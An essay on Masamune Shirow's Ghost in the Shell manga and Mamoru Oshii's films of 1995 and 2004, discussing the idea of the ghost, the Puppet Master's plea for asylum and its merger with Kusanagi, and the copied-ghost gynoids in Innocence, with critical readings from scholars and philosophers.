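# Ghost in the Shell: Shirow's 1989 manga and Oshii's films of 1995 and 2004

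## Shirow's manga and its idea of a ghost, 1989 to 2001

*Ghost in the Shell* is a science-fiction manga by Masamune Shirow. It follows a police unit through 2029 and 2030, in a Japan where many people have electronics in their brains and some have no natural body left. The unit's strangest case is a government hacking program that declares itself a living being. "Ghost" is the characters' slang for a person's consciousness or self, and much of the story is about who has one and whether a machine could. *Young Magazine Kaizokuban* ran the manga from its May 1989 issue to its December 1990 issue, and Kodansha published the collected volume in October 1991. Mamoru Oshii, the director of *Angel's Egg* (1985) and the *Patlabor* films, then made two animated films from it, *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) and *Innocence* (2004).

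Shirow is the pen name of Masanori Ota, who comes from Kobe, far from the Tokyo manga business. In Dark Horse Comics' *Dark Horse Interview, 1995* (1995) he recalled studying oil painting, teaching high school for five years, and never having bought a manga magazine before a college friend drew him into self-publishing. He worked without assistants, and an episode of *Ghost in the Shell* took him about forty days. He said computer brains were an old idea and claimed only the mixture as his own.

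The manga and the film both reached English-speaking audiences in 1995, and many people there know only the film. The plots are similar. Lozano-Méndez (2015), in *Mamoru Oshii's Exploration of the Potentialities of Consciousness*, says the two works differ mostly in mood and focus. Frederik Schodt, one of the manga's translators, thought the film had lost Shirow's playfulness and "wacky humor" (*Masamune Shirow*, 1998). In the manga, Kusanagi grins, brags and complains about work.

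### The world of 2029

In the manga, the world has fought a nuclear third world war and a non-nuclear fourth by 2029, and Asia has come out ahead. A corporate network covers the planet. The first page, which Carl Wilson quotes in Fanbase Press' *The Ghost in the Shell and the Anxiety of the Machines*, introduces Japan as a "strange corporate conglomerate-state".

Section 9 is the public-security unit that handles this state's more embarrassing crimes. Chief Daisuke Aramaki runs it and Major Motoko Kusanagi leads it in the field, with Batou, a heavily rebuilt ex-soldier, and Togusa, a former police detective who prefers to stay as natural as he can. In *Ghost in the Shell*, an essay on the manga's mass-produced people, Kapron describes one of the unit's cases, from the early chapter "Super Spartan". Kusanagi investigates a home for war orphans that turns out to be a labour camp and a government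 brainwashing centre. She has no warrant, and her team would be blamed for any scandal. She gets rid of the supervisors and leaves the children in charge.

A **shell** is the natural or manufactured body that houses a ghost. Kusanagi's is artificial except for her brain. Shirow explains in an author's note that he made her look like a mass-production model so that she would not stand out. The state owns the hardware. Kapron points out that a cyborg who resigns from Section 9 must give the body back, and that a dead cyborg is sent to the laboratory rather than buried.

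A **cyberbrain** is a human brain with electronics that connect it directly to networks. In "Junk Jungle", someone infects the cyberbrain of the Foreign Minister's interpreter, and Section 9 has two hours to find the source. The characters usually connect by a cable at the back of the neck. In Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #02* (2023), Shirow said he used cables because readers had not understood the wireless hacking in his earlier manga *Appleseed*, and a cable was something he could draw.

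**Ghost-hacking** means breaking into a cyberbrain to control its owner or plant false memories. The interpreter's attacker is a sanitation worker who runs the hack from his garbage truck in return for help in finding out why his wife wants a divorce. In fact he has no wife. Someone has hacked him too and planted memories of a marriage, which Section 9 cannot remove. Kusanagi also uses the technique on a colleague in the same chapter, when she seizes control of Togusa's body to stop him from shooting a suspect in the head.

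The **ghost** itself is harder to pin down. Komel (2016), in *The Ghost Outside Its Shell*, defines it as the individual consciousness that separates a human from a robot: a person may replace every limb and organ and remain human as long as the ghost remains. Copying one is nearly impossible, and the copy is always worse than the original. (The chapter "Robot Rondo", in which a company copies children's ghosts into sex dolls, became the seed of *Innocence*.)

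Kusanagi sees the weak point in this definition. In "Megatech Machine 2", after watching a factory assemble a cyborg, she tells a friend that she sometimes wonders whether she has already died and what she calls "me" is an artificial personality. Nobody has seen their own grey matter, she says. Perhaps you only assume you have some because of your situation, and one day the maker will come and recall a defective product. Wilson connects this to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Her doubt differs from Descartes's, though, because she takes it for granted that something is thinking and asks what kind of thing it is. She cannot settle that by looking inward, because a good enough artificial personality would find the same evidence.

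### Where the ghost came from

Shirow took his title from *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) by the Hungarian-born writer Arthur Koestler, who had borrowed the phrase from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Shirow wanted to call the manga *Ghost in the Shell* from the start, but his editor asked for something flashier, and the main Japanese title became *Kōkaku Kidōtai*, roughly "Mobile Armored Riot Police".

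Ryle coined the phrase "the ghost in the machine" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to disparage Descartes's picture of a person as a machine-like body steered by an immaterial mind inside it. Ryle thought this picture was a category mistake. He compared it to the mistake of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the university is. The visitor doesn't understand that the university is the way those places are organised. Ryle likewise thought that a mind is a matter of how a person acts and is disposed to act, and that there is no ghost inside the body.

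Koestler kept the phrase but rejected the dismissal. He held that minds are real and that living things are hierarchies in which each part is also a partly independent whole, so no single border divides mind from matter. He also thought evolution had laid a reasoning cortex over the human brain's older, emotional structures without joining them properly, and he blamed human violence on this flaw. He wanted an artificial remedy. *Human Ghosts and Hybrid Machines* (2014), a dissertation on cyborgs and identity, opens with a passage in which he hopes for "techniques which supplant biological evolution", a phrase that would also suit the Puppet Master.

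Komel groups Ryle, Koestler and Shirow as critics of Descartes. That is partly fair, but Shirow's ghost is a much more solid thing than Ryle would have allowed. Characters in the manga attack ghosts, copy them and lose them. It is less clear whether a ghost can exist entirely apart from matter. *Shirow Masamune and the Predictions of “Ghost in the Shell”* (2025), an essay on the Japanese site Nippon.com, denies that it can. On this reading, Shirow rejects the split between mind and body and treats brain, body, city and nature as one network, much as Buddhist thought denies a separate, lasting soul. The human characters mostly fit this reading, since Kusanagi can change bodies only because her brain moves with her, but the Puppet Master has no brain.

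Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) also shares an idea with the manga. It explores how a system of meaningless symbols, once it can represent itself, might come to contain something like an "I". The Puppet Master says something close to this happened to it. The debt to Hofstadter is harder to trace than the debt to Koestler, because Shirow did not mention the book when interviewers asked about his sources in 1998 and 2023. In 1998 he named books about insects, and in 2023 he named the popular-science magazine *Nikkei Science*, which he had bought on and off since 1974.

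### What Shirow said about machines and minds

Shirow's own notes to the manga fill more than thirty pages of the English edition, according to Ghost in the Shell Wiki's *Ghost in the Shell (manga)*, a fan-written entry. They range from hacking techniques to the death penalty, and the notes about ghosts are the oddest. Shirow writes about cyborgs who channel spirits, explains this by *ki*, the vital energy of East Asian medicine, and suggests a connection with the voices that some people with schizophrenia hear. He supposes that these channelers tune in to some phase of the universe that matches their own functions, rather than speak with a humanlike god. He presents this speculation as his own belief, and it suggests that he pictured a ghost as something like a receiver in contact with a larger system.

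Shirow was more down to earth with Schodt, who interviewed him in a Kobe hotel in January 1998. He said the religion in his work was closest to animism, in which gods are nature. A story about a dragon that rises from a pond and brings rain, he explained, is another way of describing how water evaporates and falls again. He also said that to build a humanoid robot you must understand what a human is, and that engineers had so far understood bones and muscles. Some people now said that chemistry explains emotions, and he asked, "if emotions are chemical, what are we?" He allowed that people might be right to feel there must be something more. But he said a robot advanced enough to live with humans as an equal might be "just a human made of different materials". He laughed as he said it, and did not expect to see such a robot in his lifetime. Still, the remark counts against defining a ghost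 as whatever robots lack.

In Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #01* (2023), Shirow named a different starting point, crediting the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, with inspiring the fictional universe that his manga share. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Once someone sets up a starting pattern, these rules alone can produce shapes that crawl across the grid, collide and sometimes produce others. In Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #03* (2023), he said his theme had been the wonder to be found within "probability and logic", and that he had no literary lesson in mind. He was looking back over thirty years, so he probably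 tidied the account somewhat. But it fits the Puppet Master, which describes itself in the manga as a life-form "spontaneously created from the sea of information", much as the game's shapes emerge from its rules.

### The Fuchikoma

Section 9 uses thinking machines before the Puppet Master appears. The Fuchikoma are small four-legged tanks that an officer can ride in or send out alone. They run partly on neurochips, which need fresh fluid every two months, and they chatter like children. Shirow likes spiders, and told Schodt that jumping spiders seemed especially close to robots because they may be thinking, yet act as if a goal had been programmed into them.

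In "Megatech Machine 1" the Fuchikoma attempt a revolution. Vázquez Gómez's *Ghost in the Shell*, a chapter-by-chapter synopsis in Spanish, describes one of them haranguing the rest about their work and how little attention the humans give them. Then Batou walks in, his own Fuchikoma follows him, and the uprising collapses. Vázquez Gómez says that Batou has been giving this machine natural oil, and that it later worries he will die one day. The synopsis also mixes in material from the later television series, so those two details may not both come from the manga. During a stakeout in "Phantom Fund", a Fuchikoma wanders off to a junk stall, tries to pay for some data hardware with one of its own arms, and runs off with the hardware when the stallholder refuses. Kusanagi has to fight without it, and it later returns with salmon roe as an apology.

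Shirow plays all this for laughs, but he gives the Fuchikoma grievances, preferences and something like guilt, and no character makes a legal argument about it. The revolt fails because one machine likes its owner. In 2023, in a remark about drawing comics, Shirow called the Fuchikoma his only characters who "move on their own", the ones he could follow without planning.

### The Puppet Master and its offspring

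The Puppet Master, called "Puppeteer" in the manga's English translation, is first rumoured to be a hacker who commits crimes through other people's cyberbrains. In July 2030 an artificial body escapes from the Megatech factory and a van hits it. Section 9 takes in the wreck, which announces that it is the Puppet Master and asks for political asylum. Section 6, the Foreign Ministry unit that built the Puppet Master as a program to hack chosen targets and steer their actions, wants it back. Raiders steal the body and Section 9 recovers it. Kusanagi connects her cyberbrain to it and makes contact with the Puppet Master before the body is lost. Her colleagues think the case is over. That September a news report shows her killing a young man while she is on duty, and she faces a hearing. An attack wrecks her body, but Batou escapes with her head. While he looks for a new body for her, the Puppet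 Master speaks to her from inside her mind and proposes that they merge. She agrees and wakes in a body that turns out to be male.

In 2023, Shirow explained this ending in physical terms, without a soul that exists apart from the body. He said Kusanagi becomes the first person with a working AI alongside her. The AI runs on a network of micromachines, which in turn runs on the nerves of her spine. He said the manga's second volume was about how such beings would then multiply, no longer concern only one person, and begin to compete.

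That volume is *Ghost in the Shell 2: Man-Machine Interface*. *Weekly Young Magazine* ran it in 1997, and Shirow reworked it heavily before Kodansha collected it in 2001. Stories from 1991 to 1996 about Section 9 without Kusanagi became a separate book, *Human-Error Processor*. *Man-Machine Interface* takes place on a single day in March 2035. Since the merger, the new being has travelled the Net, merged with other ghosts and produced offspring, which the manga calls isotopes. One of them, Motoko Aramaki, heads investigations at the conglomerate Poseidon Industrial. Someone attacks a company plant that grows organs in cloned pigs, and she meets other isotopes while hunting for the culprit. Meanwhile Tamaki Tamai, a psychic detective from a "Channeling Agency", is investigating disturbances in the universe. *The Ghost in the Shell 2*, Penguin Random House's synopsis, traces these partly to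 "the complex, evolving Motoko entity".

There are two kinds of multiplicity here, Aramaki's many bodies and the isotopes. Aramaki moves her attention among bodies around the world, so a chase in cyberspace can end with her standing up in another country. Crandol, in *Ghost in the Shell 2*, a review of the early English issues, thought this redefined human existence, but noted that the ordinary limits of networking still apply. She often needs a physical line to her target, and every connection exposes her to viruses. The isotopes share an ancestor with her but have their own histories and aims, and she has to deal with them as strangers. Lozano-Méndez finds the idea that overspecialisation leads to death especially in this volume. A family of differing descendants is one way of avoiding it, though its members obstruct one another.

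Readers have had trouble with the book. A Goodreads reviewer who had finished all three volumes could not say what this one was about. Claire Napier, in Women Write About Comics' *Ghost in the Shell* (2014), was harsher. She thought a life form of many bodies and names could have been interesting, but that Shirow never explores it and keeps drawing the bodies as pin-ups. Crandol admired the book's imagination but complained of its techno-babble. In 2023 Shirow conceded that the sequel's themes had moved so far from the first volume that he probably should have given it different characters, another setting and a new title.

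## The 1995 film: a program asks for asylum and merges with Kusanagi

After *Patlabor 2* (1993), Oshii proposed making *Jin-Roh*, but the video company Bandai Visual asked him to adapt *Ghost in the Shell* instead. The studio Production I.G animated the film for about ¥330 million, combining hand-drawn cels with computer graphics, and modelled its city on the streets of Hong Kong. It opened in Japan on 18 November 1995.

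Oshii and his screenwriter, Kazunori Itō, kept the Puppet Master case and dropped most of the rest of the manga, including the Fuchikoma. The character designer, Hiroyuki Okiura, drew an older Kusanagi, who broods more and jokes less. Months pass in the manga between the Puppet Master's request for asylum and the merger, but the film connects them with a single chase. In the film, Kusanagi wakes afterwards in a child's body rather than the man's body of the manga.

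The English dub and subtitles differ, sometimes enough to change an argument. The transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)* follows the dub.

### Project 2501

In the opening scene, a foreign diplomat tries to recruit Mizuho Daita, a government programmer. Daita has worked on Project 2501, and he says his team isn't even sure it is a bug. Then Kusanagi shoots the diplomat through a window. Section 9 learns only much later that Daita was the project's main programmer, and that Section 6 started it a year before the hacker called the Puppet Master appeared.

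The Puppet Master eventually tells Kusanagi that its work was industrial espionage and manipulating intelligence, and that it installed programs in people's ghosts to benefit chosen organisations and individuals. It became self-aware as it travelled through the networks. Its programmers regarded it as a bug and tried to isolate it in a manufactured body. It entered the body because it could not get past Section 6's barriers, but it says it tried to stay with Section 9 of its own free will. Lozano-Méndez finds this part of the plot weak because it is hard to see how a mind spread across networks could fit into one electronic brain.

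The film also shows what this work does to people. The garbage collector from the manga now believes he has a daughter as well as a wife, and he shows his workmate her photograph. After his arrest, Section 9's officers tell him that he has lived alone in a bachelor's flat for over ten years. He looks at the photograph again and cannot find her in it. When he asks whether he will get his old memory back, he is told that he never fully will and that parts of the false one may stay. The gunman who was working with him no longer knows his own name or what his mother looks like.

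How far the Puppet Master is to blame depends on when it became self-aware. Ishikawa, another Section 9 officer, suspects that the Foreign Ministry arranged the hack to get an excuse for deporting an unwanted exile, which would make the program a tool. But Daita discusses the supposed bug before anyone hacks the interpreter. If the bug was its self-awareness, the program was probably already self-aware when it ruined the garbage collector's life. It describes such work to Kusanagi without regret, and nobody asks it about the victims.

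### The argument in the laboratory

Nakamura, the chief of Section 6, comes to Section 9's laboratory to collect the damaged body, a naked female torso. He claims that the Puppet Master is a human hacker whom his team lured into the body. Aramaki concludes that the hacker's real body must now be a corpse. The Puppet Master then speaks through the torso and says there is no corpse because it has never had a body. It calls itself a sentient life-form and demands political asylum.

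Nakamura objects that it is only a program for self-preservation. In the dub it replies that one could also call DNA "nothing more than a program designed to preserve itself". This answers Nakamura, because his own drive for self-preservation also has a mechanical cause. If such a drive rules out a mind, he must drop the objection or accept that he has no mind either.

This argument doesn't show that the Puppet Master is sentient, since bacteria carry DNA too. Nakamura could also have made a better objection. A program built to protect itself would plead for its life whether or not it felt anything, so its pleading is poor evidence of feeling. Evolution gave humans a similar motive to plead, but humans have another reason to believe each other because they have the same kind of brain. That reason doesn't apply to the Puppet Master, which has no brain cells.

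The Puppet Master next argues that species use genes as a memory system and that memory makes a human being an individual. Computers, it says, have now produced another system of memory and thought, parallel to the human one. In the subtitles in The Vault Publication's *A Philosophical Analysis of Ghost in the Shell 1995* (2015), it also describes life as "a node which is born within the flow of information", an image that the dub lacks. But storing memories cannot be enough for life or feeling, because a library stores them too and is neither alive nor able to feel. By its own argument, the Puppet Master also came close to destroying an individual when it overwrote the garbage collector's past.

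One of the men tells the Puppet Master that none of this proves it is alive. In the dub, it asks whether he can prove his own existence, when neither science nor philosophy can explain what life is. In a Japanese essay on the film's American reception, Haga describes a more modest reply in the original, where the Puppet Master says it cannot offer proof because modern science has not yet defined life.

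The original version is easier to defend, because nobody can prove that something meets a definition that does not exist, and a lack of proof is not disproof. But any speaker could say the same, including a tape recorder playing the Puppet Master's lines. People also recognise clear cases without a definition. They know that a horse is alive and a brick is not, though nobody can say exactly what life is. The dub also confuses existence, life and sentience. The Puppet Master plainly exists, but the men doubt whether it feels or understands anything.

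When someone finally asks whether it is an artificial intelligence, the program says that it is not an "A.I." but a living, thinking entity created in the sea of information. By any ordinary definition it is an A.I., since it is software from a project led by an artificial-intelligence researcher. Its denial makes more sense as a claim that people made the program but nobody designed its self-awareness. This is a fair distinction, but it wouldn't settle whether the mind is real, because a mind built on purpose would be no less a mind.

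The best evidence comes from a scan that Section 9 made before the torso spoke. It found no human brain cells but did find signs of a ghost in the body's backup brain. The signal, or "ghost-line", resembled what technicians see when someone copies a human ghost, but without the usual deterioration. The scan does not depend on the Puppet Master's testimony, and the lack of deterioration counts against the obvious explanation that the ghost is a copy of some human's. The scan is not conclusive, and the doctor says that only a dive into the ghost could settle the matter. The test was presumably also developed on humans, and a program whose job was to break into ghosts might have learned to imitate one. Still, the scan is better evidence than anything in the famous speech, and nobody mentions it during the argument.

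### Asylum from its own government

The film has two other asylum cases, both about humans. The foreign diplomat says that his country may offer anyone protection and safe passage, and that Daita has signed a request for asylum. The former British diplomat Charles Crawford, writing about the film on his blog, thinks this is legally wrong. An embassy cannot normally give a citizen of the host country a status that the host must respect, though some Latin American states have agreed among themselves to allow it. Daita's request is therefore worthless while he is still in Japan.

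Colonel Maless, an exile in Japan, led the former junta of the Gavel Republic. Crawford points out that he can apply for asylum because he has left Gavel for Japan. The foreign minister would rather deport him to protect relations with Gavel's new government, and is looking for an acceptable reason.

The Puppet Master's position is closer to Daita's. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who cannot or will not rely on its protection because of a well-founded fear of persecution. The persecution must be based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The Puppet Master has something to fear, but it has not left the country that made it, and it is asking one arm of the Japanese government to protect it from another. Section 6 also wants it back mainly to keep a secret, which is not one of the listed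 reasons. The drafters of the Convention were also thinking of human beings when they wrote "person".

The Puppet Master's record is another obstacle to asylum. The UN refugee agency's page *The 1951 Refugee Convention and 1967 Protocol* quotes a clause that denies the Convention's protection to anyone seriously suspected of a serious non-political crime outside the country of refuge before admission. Section 9's file on it includes stock manipulation and several acts of terrorism, and the Puppet Master was wanted internationally before it was known to have operated in Japan. One of the men in the laboratory says that even if it has a ghost, the state does not free criminals. But only someone who can be responsible for an act can be a criminal, so if the Puppet Master is just a program, the criminals are the people who ran it.

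Japan could still have granted asylum, because a state can shelter someone whom the Convention does not cover. The Puppet Master needed recognition as a legal person, with rights against its own government. Lozano-Méndez asks whether it could claim human rights because it is sentient and intelligent, and then raises the more disturbing possibility that it is a more evolved form of life, which perhaps humans can no more judge than animals can judge humans. That does not seem right. Judges rule on people cleverer than themselves, and the Puppet Master can wrong a garbage collector even if its mind is superior.

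Nobody rules on the asylum request. Section 6's hidden agents attack the laboratory and carry off the torso. Aramaki admits that he would have handed it over anyway and only wanted a statement first. He sends Kusanagi to get it back, or to destroy it if she can't. A few minutes earlier, in the dub, the Puppet Master had taken comfort from the country's lack of a death penalty.

### Why it wants to merge

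Kusanagi has her own reasons for going after it. Seeing the torso has revived her doubt about whether she was ever human, a doubt she also has in the manga. Batou tells her that she has human brain cells and that people treat her as human. She answers that only this treatment makes her feel human. The Puppet Master asks for the same treatment and does not get it. Kusanagi also asks Batou what would be special about being human if a cyberbrain could produce a ghost by itself.

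Kusanagi chases the kidnappers to an abandoned museum, where she rips off her arms trying to pull open a tank before Batou arrives and destroys it. He connects her to the torso, and the Puppet Master tells her it is alive but incomplete, because it can neither reproduce nor die. Kusanagi points out that it can copy itself. It replies that a copy is identical to the original, so one virus could wipe out every copy. Living things avoid this by producing varied offspring and then dying, which leaves only their genes behind. The Puppet Master wants to fuse with Kusanagi into a new being, whose descendants will spread through the Net.

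Kusanagi cannot consistently reject the argument for variety, because she gave it to Togusa as her reason for hiring him, a mostly natural man. A team whose members all react alike has a shared weakness, as do uniform crops and computers running identical software. But the Puppet Master could get variety without her by making random changes to its copies. Its best answer would be that she brings something from outside its rules. Lozano-Méndez notes that the plot never explains how a system with limited procedures and options could produce anything truly unpredictable.

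The Puppet Master's wish to die is harder to justify. Death can help a population by making room for new forms, but it does nothing for the individual who dies. The Puppet Master seems to want death because living things die and it wants to be fully alive. But something can be alive without having every trait typical of living things. A mule is alive although it can hardly ever reproduce, and Kusanagi says in the same conversation that she cannot bear children.

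In return she would gain its abilities and a network far beyond her present reach. The offer appeals to her sense of being confined. Earlier, on a boat after a dive in the harbour, she told Batou that her body, her memories and her access to the Net limit her as well as make her who she is. The merger also gets her out of a body that Section 9 owns, since Batou finds her next one on the black market.

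### Whether Kusanagi survives

Kusanagi asks for a guarantee that she will still be herself. The Puppet Master says there isn't one, and in the dub it adds, "Your effort to remain what you are is what limits you." It may well be right that she would change anyway, but people don't usually change over a lifetime by merging with someone else.

The translations differ on how much the merger will change Kusanagi and the Puppet Master. In the subtitles that Lozano-Méndez quotes, both will be "slightly changed", neither will lose anything, and it should be impossible to tell them apart afterwards. The dub has no "slightly", and in it the Puppet Master speaks openly of a new and unique entity. A viewer of the subtitled film could reasonably think Kusanagi has accepted a smaller risk than in the dub.

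It is not clear that Kusanagi accepts the merger. Lozano-Méndez says she agrees willingly. Aida (2022), in *For Now We See in a Mirror, Dimly*, thinks the attack by Section 6's snipers forces the merger before she can choose. In the dub she never says yes. Her last words before the merger are a question about why the Puppet Master picked her. By then it is speaking through her body, and Batou can no longer hear her side.

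The being that wakes in the child's body tells Batou that it is neither the Major nor the Puppet Master. This makes sense if the two contributed equally, because the newcomer cannot be identical to two different beings and there would be no reason to pick one. But their contributions may not have been equal, since Kusanagi's brain survived while the snipers destroyed the Puppet Master's body. Anyone who thinks that a person goes wherever their brain goes should conclude that Kusanagi survived and acquired a great deal of new content.

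The new being's memories link it to both Kusanagi and the Puppet Master. It knows Batou, and it understands a biblical verse that the Puppet Master recited in Kusanagi's head on the boat. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1971 that when two people fuse, it is a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer to whether each survives, because what matters in survival can be present to a degree. His view fits the film better than a yes or no. Something of Kusanagi survives, and the Puppet Master was right not to promise her more.

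### Mother, bride or buddha

Scholars have mostly discussed the merger as a form of reproduction. Orbaugh (2002), in *Sex and the Single Cyborg*, starts from a joke in the opening scene, where Batou complains of noise in Kusanagi's brain and she says that she is having her period, although her body is artificial. (In the dub the cause is a loose wire, so the joke disappears.) Orbaugh takes the joke as a sign that the film is about how cyborgs could reproduce at all. A factory can replace Kusanagi's body indefinitely, but this doesn't combine her with anyone else or produce anyone new. The merger does both, without sexual organs or pregnancy. It takes place between two limbless female torsos, and Kusanagi becomes her own offspring. Orbaugh does not find this very hopeful, though, because the only escape from surveillance is to give up the body.

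Silvio (1999), in *Refiguring the Radical Cyborg in Mamoru Oshii's Ghost in the Shell*, argues that the film only looks radical. Kusanagi is stronger than the men around her, yet the camera lingers on her naked body and never on theirs. At the end the Puppet Master tells her, in the translation Silvio uses, "you will bear my offspring onto the net itself". Silvio finds this strange because she becomes part of the new being rather than giving birth to it. He argues that the old language of motherhood still turns her into a vessel, and that the child's body at the end strengthens the effect.

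The dub weakens one part of this, since Kusanagi says she will bear "our varied offspring", which at least makes the children hers too. But she still bears them, and the dub doesn't change the nudity. Haga reports the scholar Christopher Bolton's objection that Silvio treats a drawing too much like a filmed woman. Bolton compares Kusanagi to the puppets of Japanese bunraku theatre, whose bodies audiences know to be artificial. That may explain why viewers can watch her body come apart without much shock, but not why the animators undressed her and not Batou.

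Aida agrees with Silvio and adds that Kusanagi is a bride as well as a mother. The song over the opening credits is about a wedding. In a 1996 interview that Aida translates, Oshii called the film a romance and said he had first imagined a climax more like a church wedding. The museum would stand in for the church, and the last bullet would ring on the armour like a bell. Aida thinks this undoes what was interesting about Kusanagi, who began as a mixture of human and machine that did not fit the usual categories. The film makes her fit them by marrying her off. Oshii's remarks make the wedding reading hard to dismiss, although the marriage is an odd one because neither partner survives it as a separate being.

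Akira Masaki, a specialist in Japanese and Tibetan Buddhism, sees Kusanagi's merger with the Puppet Master as a possible escape from the cycle of reincarnation. In an interview about the films in *The Spiritual Dimension of 'Ghost in the Shell'* (Fujimura, 2026), he said that moving from one artificial body to another reminded him of reincarnation, and he compared the ghost to the Buddhist idea of emptiness, that nothing exists independently of everything else. He also said that Japan's animist traditions, in which objects can have spirits, made it easier for audiences there to accept a machine with a soul. His reading of the merger fits Kusanagi, who feels trapped and wants to get out, but it fits the Puppet Master badly, because the program asks for offspring and a death of its own, and a buddha leaves both behind.

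## Innocence, 2004: what is owed to the gynoids

Oshii thought he had finished the story when Kusanagi left at the end of the first film. He told Masaki Yamada, the novelist who wrote the prequel to *Innocence*, that his studio wanted a big title from him and had turned down the first project he proposed (*Mamoru Oshii & Masaki Yamada*, Animage, 2003). He wrote the script of *Innocence* in about two weeks. Potential backers abroad found it too complicated and asked for a love story, though he thought it already was one. The film opened in Japan in March 2004.

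The plot comes from the manga chapter "Robot Rondo", where the sex-doll case is one of several and Kusanagi still leads Section 9. Oshii moved the case to 2032, three years after her disappearance, and gave it to Togusa and Batou, who misses her. He also added many dolls and quotations.

### The Locus Solus case

The company Locus Solus makes **gynoids**, robots in female form. Its Hadaly 2052 model looks like an adolescent girl and has sexual organs, and the company has been giving it away for testing. Several of these gynoids kill their owners. *Dis/Corporatization* (Tong, 2019) explains that Section 9 takes the case because the recipients include politicians and retired public-safety officials. Batou finds one of the gynoids holding the head of a policeman it has killed. It attacks him, whispers "Help me" and tears open its own chest, and he shoots it.

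Investigators find an illegal ghost in the remains. Meanwhile someone murders Volkerson (Walkson or Vaucanson in other translations), who inspected the company's gynoids before shipment. A gynoid had killed a yakuza boss, and the gang blamed Volkerson. Batou shoots his way through the gang's bar. Soon afterwards Kim, a former soldier with ties to Locus Solus, hacks Batou's cyberbrain and makes him shoot his own arm in a shop. Kim traps Batou and Togusa in a false reality, but Kusanagi has left a warning that helps Batou see through it.

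The trail ends at a factory ship in international waters. Batou boards it while Togusa breaks into its security system through Kim's brain. The system's counterattack kills Kim, and the unsold gynoids attack everyone on board. Kusanagi remotely takes control of one gynoid and fights beside Batou.

On the ship they find rows of metal capsules with girls inside. The yakuza trafficked the girls for Locus Solus, which has been copying their ghosts into the gynoids to make them more lifelike, a process called **ghost dubbing**. Kusanagi explains that scientists tried mass copying on animals but gave it up because it destroyed the original. One girl can still talk. She says that Volkerson learned what was happening and felt remorse, and that they tampered with the process so the gynoids would cause trouble and bring the police.

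### The dispute over the dolls

Batou is angry with the girl. In the subtitles that Tong quotes, he complains that she and Volkerson didn't "consider the victims", meaning "the dolls endowed with souls" rather than the humans. The girl screams that she "didn't want to become a doll". In the fuller wording on the Ghost in the Shell Wiki, Kusanagi then says that people weep for the blood of a bird but not of a fish, and adds, "Blessed are those with a voice." She says that if the dolls had voices too, they would have screamed, "I didn't want to become human."

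She is right that a creature that cannot complain may get less sympathy than it deserves. But one gynoid did ask for help before Batou shot it. It isn't clear whose plea this was, since the words could have come from the girl in the capsule through the copy. *The Deconstruction of Dolls*, a feminist essay on the film, treats the dolls as speaking collectively, in a sense borrowed from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. On that reading, the plea could belong to both the girls and the gynoids, but we still wouldn't know whether any gynoid feels anything.

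It is also odd to imagine a doll objecting that it has become human. The doll had no wishes before the dubbing gave it a copy of a girl's ghost. If the copy kept her memories, it would remember being a girl and then waking up as a sex robot, and it would scream the same thing she did. If it kept none of them, it would have no earlier life to prefer.

The girls have the clearest complaint, because Locus Solus kidnapped them, locked them up and ruined their minds for profit. This would be wrong even if the gynoids had no inner life.

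Killing the owners was also wrong whether or not the gynoids were conscious. Haraway, the police forensic scientist, says that owning such a gynoid is embarrassing but hardly illegal, and some owners may not have known where the ghosts came from. Tong, less charitably, points out that the ghosts made the product so desirable, and suspects that clients wanted a real girl's reactions, including her distress. Even if that is true of the owners, it isn't true of the policemen the first gynoid killed. The girl has a strong excuse, because she was a captive child with no other way to call for help. Volkerson's excuse is weaker because he could leave the ship, though he had some reason to distrust the authorities, since his employer was giving gynoids to officials.

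Whether the gynoids are conscious affects who is to blame for the killings. If they aren't, Volkerson and the girl committed them using machines. If they are, the gynoids may share some of the blame, but not much, because someone else altered their minds to make them dangerous.

Only Batou's complaint depends entirely on the gynoids being conscious. He also blames the wrong people first. If the gynoids can suffer, Locus Solus was the first to wrong them, by putting minds into bodies made for their owners' sexual use. Volkerson and the girl made this worse by giving them damaged ghosts and setting them up to kill. Batou also destroys many of them on the ship, though in self-defence.

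The gynoids' ghosts are copied from girls, who certainly feel, so there is better reason to think the gynoids feel something than there was for the Puppet Master, whose mind was not copied from anyone. But ghosts copy badly in this world. A poor copy of a girl might suffer as she does, or it might keep her gestures but lose her capacity to suffer.

### Haraway's children and Descartes's doll

Haraway works in a laboratory hung with bags of broken gynoids. She finds that the gynoids that killed had escaped "Moral Code #3", which requires a robot to maintain its existence without injuring humans. The code is altered from the Third Law of Robotics in a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human, the Second requires it to obey orders, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The film's code combines self-protection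 with the ban on injury. Cancelling it therefore frees a robot to kill and to destroy itself, and the first gynoid tries to do both.

However, cancelling a rule against killing doesn't give a robot a reason to kill. Tong suggests that the killings were a traumatic response to sexual slavery. She also notes that the gynoids contained combat programming, which explains how they could overpower policemen but not why they turned on their owners. Trauma would explain that, but so would Volkerson's tampering if it simply made them violent.

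Haraway then asks the detectives whether they have children. If a human being is someone with a settled identity who acts from free will, she says, small children don't qualify, although they look human. She thinks a girl playing with a doll is already doing something very like bringing up a child, not practising for it, and that bringing up a child is the easiest way to achieve the old dream of making artificial life. Togusa, who has a young daughter, protests that children are not dolls.

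Togusa is right, and Haraway's definition is the problem. A two-year-old without a settled identity can still be hurt, and nobody thinks parents may do as they like with one. But her comparison also helps the gynoids in a way she doesn't mention. If a child matters without a settled identity or free will, then lacking them isn't enough to show that a gynoid doesn't matter.

The scientist looks like Donna Haraway, the American philosopher who wrote *A Cyborg Manifesto*, and shares her name. Yet Oshii told Ueno that he had never seen a photograph of her (*War and Anime in the Age of Machine-Oriented Ontology*, 2016). He was surprised to learn that she had also written a book about humans and dogs, one of his favourite subjects.

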